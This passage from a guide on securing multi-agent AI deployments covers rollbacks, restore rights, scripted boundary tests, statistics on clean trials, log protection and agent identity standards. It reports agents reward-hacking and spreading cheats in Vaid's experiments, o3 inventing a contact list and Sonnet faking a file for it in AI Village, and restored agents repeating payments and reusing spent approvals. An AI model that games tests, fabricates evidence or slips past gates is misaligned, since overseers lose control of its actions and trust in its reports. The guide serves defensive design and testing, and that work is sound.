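The designer also has to decide whether the agent should remember what happened after the copy was made. In Guo and colleagues' system, the agent keeps that memory and receives a note about the rollback, so it can avoid repeating the failed attempt. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context but gives it a separate memory of earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) separates reusable lessons from statements about the system's state, which may be false after the restore. These methods suit honest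 mistakes, but if planted text caused the problem, keeping the agent's memory of that period could also keep the planted text.

With existing tools, it can be hard to predict which changes a rollback will undo. A Cursor user reported in *In 2.0 undo checkpoint is not agent-independent* that undoing one agent's changes had undone those of every active agent, which Cursor's staff called "a critical regression". *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents* reports the opposite problem, and staff confirmed that a rollback didn't fully undo changes made by helper agents. The booking company should test any undo button with two agents running before relying on it.

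For four agents, coordinated nightly checkpoints are probably enough. If only one agent needs to be restored between checkpoints, it should read the current task list, repository and server status before it acts.

### Effects that a rollback can't undo

Restoring a backup cannot undo effects outside the system, such as an email that a customer has read. For these, designers use *compensating actions*, new actions that counteract earlier ones. *POLAR* (2026) traces the use of compensating actions in software to a 1987 database method called the Saga pattern. When a long job fails partway through, the system runs the compensating actions in the reverse order of the original steps.

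| Action | Compensating action | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Installing a faulty release | Reinstall the previous one | Whatever customers did in the meantime |
| Changing a booking | Write back the old details | Anything the customer arranged because of the change |
| Taking a payment | Refund it | Fees, and a few days without the money |
| Sending a wrong message | Send a correction | The customer has read both |
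| Publishing a password | Replace the password | Anything someone did with it first |

Guo and colleagues' system records the old values of database rows before an agent changes them, so it can restore them. It refuses any outside request whose effects it can't offset. These two safeguards added 3% to the completion time on 50 database tasks. The prototype handles only database changes, and a strict version of the refusal rule would stop the planner from emailing customers.

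The method also assumes that nobody else changes the same data. Suppose the coder raises a room's price from 80 to 90, and an engineer then sets it to 95. Undoing the coder's change would write back 80 and overwrite the engineer's price. With several agents, the undo step should first check that the row still holds the value the agent wrote, and ask a person if it doesn't.

Holding back outside actions until someone has checked the whole job would avoid the need to undo them. But *CoAgent* points out that an agent fixing a live system often has to see the effect of one change before choosing the next.

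Even a correct restore can cause new damage, because the restored agent may repeat something it has already done. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a point just before an irreversible action it had completed. The agent repeated the action in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. Services usually detect repeats by a reference number, but the restored agent generated a new number each time, so the repeat looked like a new request. None of the 12 agent frameworks Zheng and colleagues surveyed guaranteed that each action would happen only once.

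They propose a log of irreversible actions, kept outside the agent, that a program checks after every restore. If the agent asks to repeat a payment, it gets the old receipt instead. They haven't built or tested this system, and it relies on a language model to judge whether two requests are the same. The booking company could avoid relying on a model by having its gate assign each task a reference number that stays the same after a restore. This works for a payment tied to one task, but not for an action the agent came up with on its own.

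*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27. Even fewer had a mechanism for undoing external effects.

### The right to restore

Restoring an old version of an agent overrides its current version. If the coder could restore the deployer's settings from March, it could bring back an installation step that an engineer removed in April, even without permission to edit those settings. The right to restore another agent is therefore a modify right, and it needs its own entry in the access matrix and arrow in the graph.

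Restoring can also bring back authority that someone has used up or withdrawn. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, an agent returned to a point where it still held a single-use approval. A service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it again both times, while one that kept its own record of used approvals rejected every attempt. The gate at the booking company should keep such a record where no restore can alter it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a separate security study that found five ways for checkpoints and rollbacks to fail across five frameworks, including double payments and unauthorised forwarding of email.

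Permission to restore backups can also let an agent delete them. When a Railway customer restores a volume backup, Railway removes every newer backup, although it keeps the volume that the restored one replaces. An agent allowed to restore any backup could therefore delete all the later ones by restoring the oldest. In *'Restore Checkpoint' permanently destroys change history*, a Cursor user reported that a restore had permanently discarded later work, despite a message that the user could undo it.

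At the booking company, the backup keeper may therefore make copies and restore them to a spare machine, but restoring over anything live goes through the gate:

1. An engineer approves the exact copy and the exact agent or database to restore.
2. The gate suspends the agents that use it and saves the current state, so that the engineer can reverse the restore.
3. The backup keeper loads the old copy next to the live version, and the engineer compares them.
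4. The gate applies the current permissions, new credentials and the list of erased customers.
5. It checks the log for messages, payments and approvals since the copy, and marks them as done.
6. It switches to the restored version and lets the agents continue.

Railway's point-in-time recovery already works like step 3. It creates a second database and leaves the original running, so the customer can check the new one before switching to it.

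The procedure is slow when the bookings database fails at three in the morning and no engineer answers. The company could approve one restore in advance. If the live database fails its health check, the gate may load last night's copy, provided it saves the failed version first. An agent that could make the check fail could then trigger a restore and erase that day's bookings from the live system, so no agent should control the check, and the saved version should go straight into the locked account.

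## Testing whether the boundaries hold

The booking company now has an access matrix, gates, separate identities, a deletion procedure and locked backups, but someone still has to check that the running system matches the design. Ideally this reviewer didn't work on the design, because designers tend to test the routes they have already thought of. The reviewer runs four tests, starting with the one that takes the least work, and repeats them whenever the system changes.

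### Recomputing effective authority

In the first test, the reviewer repeats the search for effective authority, using the live permissions. The reviewer exports these from every system that grants permissions: the login system, the repository, the database, the hosting provider, each machine's file permissions and the gate's policy.

Under the current design, only engineers write the agents' instructions and settings, so each of the four agents should reach only itself and its own helpers. Suppose the search shows the coder reaching the deployer because an engineer added the coder to a group that can write the deployer's settings during an outage, and nobody removed it. The live permissions deviate from a correct design, so the reviewer goes back to the assignment of roles. If the live permissions match the matrix but the matrix left out an arrow, the company has to redo the inventory.

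The search can only use what the exports contain. Nobody at PocketOS knew that its token could delete storage volumes, so a search based on the staff's understanding of that token would have missed the danger. The next test therefore involves attempting the actions themselves.

### Attempting the forbidden actions

For each forbidden deletion or change, the reviewer sets up a harmless target, such as a dummy agent or an empty database, with the same permissions as the real one. A script then attempts the action with each agent's credentials. The company's inventory had 36 cells, and three other agents could interfere with each. Trying four actions (stop, change, lock and delete) for each of these 108 combinations takes at most 432 attempts, which a script can finish in minutes.

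It is better to test the boundaries with a script than to ask the agents to attempt forbidden actions. If the reviewer asks the coder to delete the dummy database, the model may refuse even though its permissions allow the deletion, and the test would miss the problem. The reviewer should also inspect the target and ignore the reply, since a storage service can report success when it has only hidden a file. The script should include some legitimate actions too, because a gate that refuses everything would otherwise pass.

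If a forbidden action succeeds through the gate, the gate's conditions are wrong. If it succeeds by bypassing the gate, some agent holds a credential that only the gate should have, and the reviewer returns to the step on identities.

The reviewer should also try to use the deployer's token from the coder's machine. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that ordinary access tokens don't prove who is presenting them. Finally, the reviewer should stop the coder while its helpers are working. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown pass down to every helper, so if one keeps running, the reviewer should return to the rules on delegation.

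### What a clean result proves

A check that follows fixed rules always gives the same answer to the same request, so one attempt at each action is enough. When the result depends on a model, the reviewer needs many trials.

Suppose the reviewer sends the planner 300 customer messages with planted instructions to get the backup keeper deleted, and the planner never requests the deletion. If *p* is the chance of a breach in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

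*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If the true failure rate were above about 1%, 300 trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound. With no failures, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but 300 trials aren't enough to establish that.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound per trial | Breaches this still allows in 10,000 opportunities |
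| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | about 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 1 |

The bound also depends on how the reviewer chose the trials. If the 300 trials were 30 messages sent ten times each, and the planner always reacted to a message in the same way, the reviewer has only 30 independent trials and a bound of 9.5%. The trials must also resemble real use. A bound based on typical messages doesn't apply to a determined attacker, who looks for the messages that work.

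The main thing to test is whether every route to a restricted action passes through the rule-based gate. Even many refusals at the gate don't show that other routes are blocked. At Railway, for example, the 48-hour delay on deletions made through the website didn't apply to deletions made by command.

The reviewer therefore lists the routes to each dangerous action. For deleting the bookings database, these include the gate's own tool, a command line, a database client, the hosting provider's website and command interface, the restore function, and any clean-up scripts. For each route, the reviewer finds out which credential it needs and who holds that credential. The reviewer also compares the database's own log with the gate's log, where every deletion should have a matching entry. An unmatched deletion means something bypassed the gate, but this check finds only routes that someone has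 already used.

### Giving agents conflicting tasks

In the third test, the reviewer runs all the agents together in a copy of the system and gives them tasks that can't all succeed, as Anthropic did with its three server migrations. For example, the reviewer could tell the coder to free most of the disk on a test server and the backup keeper to store a trial restore on the same server. The copy needs its own credentials and no connection to the live servers, because the agents may do what the reviewer is worried about.

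Reid and colleagues advise starting with a few agents and a small set of actions, then adding more as confidence grows. They also recommend injecting faults to see whether the system contains them or makes them worse. Examples include a missing helper, a delayed reply, a corrupted result or contradictory results from two tools. They warn that failures between agents often take time to develop, so a short test may miss them.

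Several results count as failures:

- An agent succeeds in a forbidden action. The reviewer goes back to the gates.
- An agent harms another by using a permission it is supposed to have. The roles are too broad, or the inventory missed a shared resource.
- The agents settle the conflict among themselves and no person hears about it. The company needs a rule on when to ask a human, and a program that raises an alarm when two tasks want the same resource.

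Testing the agents one at a time would miss most of the problems that arise when they interact. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look it up, Sonnet created an empty file named as if it contained the list, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

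### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents in Emergence World behaved differently in mixed groups, but that study had few runs. The best controlled evidence comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents.

The experiments measured *reward hacking*, or earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code to suit particular test inputs. Agents that couldn't finish were to write "ABORT" and explain why. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

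When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of teammates' code, marked "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest cheated 2% of the time.

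Those figures all come from one model, gpt-5.6-luna, which Vaid used in 14 of the 17 experiments. Other models varied widely. One accepted cheat in the record raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases with an accepted cheat in the record. Small details of the set-up also mattered. Of 68 lone agents given a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated without having seen another agent do so.

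Catching a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that later saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When an unlabelled record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated if there was no warning, 12 if there was one warning and 2 if there were two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated even after a warning.

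The evidence on whether the habit of cheating lasts is mixed. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. All 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule on the second problem.

None of these agents gained access it hadn't been given, changed another agent or deleted anyone's data. They broke a written rule about how to do their own work, and a model may treat deleting a colleague's files as far more serious. Vaid also notes that most experiments began with a planted cheat and that all of them used one kind of programming task. The 94% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often agents will exceed their permissions. Nor is it evidence against gates, which work even when an agent tries to break the rule.

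It does show that a written rule can hold when agents are tested alone but fail once they see others break it and succeed. The reviewer can test for this in the copy of the system by giving half the runs a clean task record and the other half a record in which another agent finished its job by a prohibited shortcut and the system marked the job as done. If agents break the rule more often in the second group, the restriction should move from the instructions to a gate.

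Evidence from real deployments is harder to interpret. Anderson describes an incident in which bad behaviour seems to have spread among a group of agents through a message board. But the agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it isn't clear how much the board influenced them.

### Testing the people who approve actions

The engineers who approve deletions and restores are part of the boundary, so the reviewer tests them too. Reid and colleagues suggest slipping known bad requests into the approval queue, then comparing how many the engineers catch under normal load with how many they catch when they have plenty of time.

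Suppose the engineers catch 14 of 20 bad requests during ordinary work and 19 of 20 without time pressure. The difference suggests approval fatigue, so the company should change its gates to require approval less often. NIST compares the problem to attacks that send someone login prompts until they approve one without thinking. The one bad request that the engineers missed even without time pressure suggests that the approval screen doesn't show them the right facts.

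### Restoring against a time limit

Before the fourth test, the company decides how long it can manage without its bookings and how much data it can accept losing. Suppose the limits are two hours of downtime and one day of data. The reviewer picks a date without telling the engineer on duty. On that date, the reviewer announces that the database is gone and starts timing. The engineer restores it to a spare machine using only the written procedure.

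| Step | Minutes |
| --- | --- |
| Reaching an engineer who can approve the restore | 45 |
| Finding the right copy | 20 |
| Loading it | 30 |
| Checking bookings, permissions and payments | 40 |
| Total | 135 |

This test fails by 15 minutes, although loading the copy took only 30 minutes. Having a second person who can approve restores at night would help more than faster storage. Similarly, PocketOS's restore took half an hour but came two days after the deletion.

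A restore also fails if it finishes on time with the wrong contents. The reviewer compares the number of bookings with the last known count and opens a few specific bookings. A restored agent should have its current permissions and must not repeat payments it has already made. The reviewer revisits the backup design if copies are missing or unreadable, and the restore procedure if approval is delayed.

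### Repeating the tests

All four tests must be rerun after any change of model, tool or role. A new model may react differently to the same message, so the count of clean trials restarts at zero. A new tool may open a route around the gate, and a new role may create an arrow.

The tests that depend on model behaviour take a lot of computing time. If each conflict test lasts four hours, 300 of them take 1,200 hours, or two and a half days with 20 copies of the system running at once. The scripted tests take almost no computing time, so the company can run them every night. This is another reason to put the most dangerous actions behind gates, since the company then has much less to prove again when it adopts a new model.

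### Permissions that accumulate

Permissions also grow in ways that nobody recognizes as changes. NIST lists this "entitlements creep" among the existing problems that agents will make worse, because an agent may try many routes to a goal and use whatever access it finds.

The company can detect the growth by comparing the permissions an agent holds with the ones its logs show it using. Here is how the coder's might look over six months:

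| Month | Permissions held | Used in the past 30 days | Other main agents it reaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 6 | 6 | none |
| March | 8 | 7 | none |
| June | 11 | 5 | deployer |

In March, the coder got access to live bookings for the double-booking repair, and it kept that access after the repair. By June, it had not used six of its permissions for a month. Each of the six needs a named person who can explain why the coder still has it. The last column comes from the search for effective authority, because logs don't record powers an agent has never used.

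Automatically removing every unused permission would be a mistake, because the backup keeper may go a year without needing to restore anything and then need to do so urgently. For rare but necessary actions, the company can replace the permanent permission with a temporary one that an engineer grants when it is needed. Every other new permission can have an expiry date, so that someone has to decide whether to keep it.

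The logs may also show an agent using a permission it isn't supposed to hold, which usually means it has someone else's credential. A run of refused requests deserves attention too, because it may lead somebody to widen the agent's access just to stop the refusals.

### Protecting the logs

These checks are reliable only if no agent can change or delete the record of its own actions, either directly or through another agent. At the booking company, the gate can add log entries but can't change old ones. The logs go to a separate locked account, as the backups do. Nobody can delete an entry before its retention period ends, including the engineers, because an engineer who approved a bad deletion would have a motive to remove the record.

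Read access to logs needs limits too. NIST notes that keys and tokens are often left unprotected in logs, so an agent that can read a log may be able to act as another agent. Logs also contain text from customers, which could hijack an agent that reads it. Only the engineers and a simple monitoring program read the full logs. If the company wants an agent to summarise the logs, that agent should get a copy without credentials and have no other permissions.

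One way to reveal tampering is to include in each log entry a *hash* of the previous entry, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. If an old entry is changed, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. Deleting the newest entries causes no mismatch, so the gate also sends the latest hash to another account every few minutes. If the gate can't write to the log, perhaps because an agent has filled the disk, it should refuse dangerous actions until it can.

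Reid and colleagues recommend recording each agent's actions, messages and intermediate results under an identity specific to the running copy. A complete log can still be hard to use, so they also suggest measuring how long people take to reconstruct finished jobs from it and what they miss.

### Standards for agent identity and authorization

The company can use standards instead of inventing its own credentials, although work on standards specifically for agents is at an early stage. In a draft NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to apply least privilege to agents whose actions are hard to predict, and how to update permissions when an agent gains tools. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing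 for a November talk. NIST's project to demonstrate working solutions was still at the planning stage then.

In September, NIST (2026) also issued its final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and in October it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) works through the example of an invoice-processing agent, including how to log its actions and revoke its access.

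NIST advises companies to start with existing standards, and several of these match tests that the reviewer already runs:

| Purpose | Standard | What the reviewer can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give each program its own identity | SPIFFE | No two agents share a credential |
| Grant limited access without sharing a password | OAuth 2.0 | Each token covers only its task and expires |
| Make a stolen token useless to others | DPoP | The deployer's token fails on the coder's machine |
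| Describe one permitted action in detail | Rich Authorization Requests | A token for one server fails on another |
| Carry narrowed authority along a chain of agents | Transaction Tokens, still in development | A helper never has more authority than its parent |
| Let tools ask a separate gate for a decision | AuthZEN | Every tool sends its requests to the gate |

Newer proposals are less settled. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals, both called AAuth. One is contributing to work at the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, and the other would extend OAuth. A third proposal, AIMS, is under discussion at the Internet Engineering Task Force. A company that builds on any of them now should expect to change its system later. Following a standard also doesn't show that the permissions are right, because a correctly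 signed token can still allow an agent to delete the wrong database.

### Checklist for the reviewer

The answer to each question is yes only if the reviewer has seen the evidence. Missing evidence counts as a no.

| Question | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Does each agent reach only the agents that the design allows? | Search results from live permissions |
| Did every forbidden action fail with every agent's credentials? | Script log and the state of the targets |
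| Did the legitimate actions in the same run succeed? | Script log |
| Does every deletion match an entry in the gate's log? | Logs of the gate and the target systems |
| Did a token copied to another agent's machine fail? | Script log |
| Did stopping each agent also stop its helpers? | List of running processes |
| Did the agents handle conflicting tasks without harming each other, and report the conflict? | Records from the copied system |
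| Does every claim of zero breaches give the number of trials and the upper bound? | Test report |
| Did the engineers catch the required share of planted bad requests? | Approval records |
| Did the last trial restore meet its limits and pass its checks? | Timed restore record |
| Are the backups safe from every agent that can destroy the original data? | Search results and attempted deletions |
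| Does every permission have an owner, a reason and an expiry or review date? | Permission register |
| Has someone reviewed every permission that went unused this month? | Usage report with decisions |
| Did attempts to edit or delete log entries fail and raise an alarm? | Alarm record |
| Could an uninvolved engineer reconstruct a finished job from the logs? | Written reconstruction |
| Are all these results newer than the last change of model, tool or role? | Change log and test dates |
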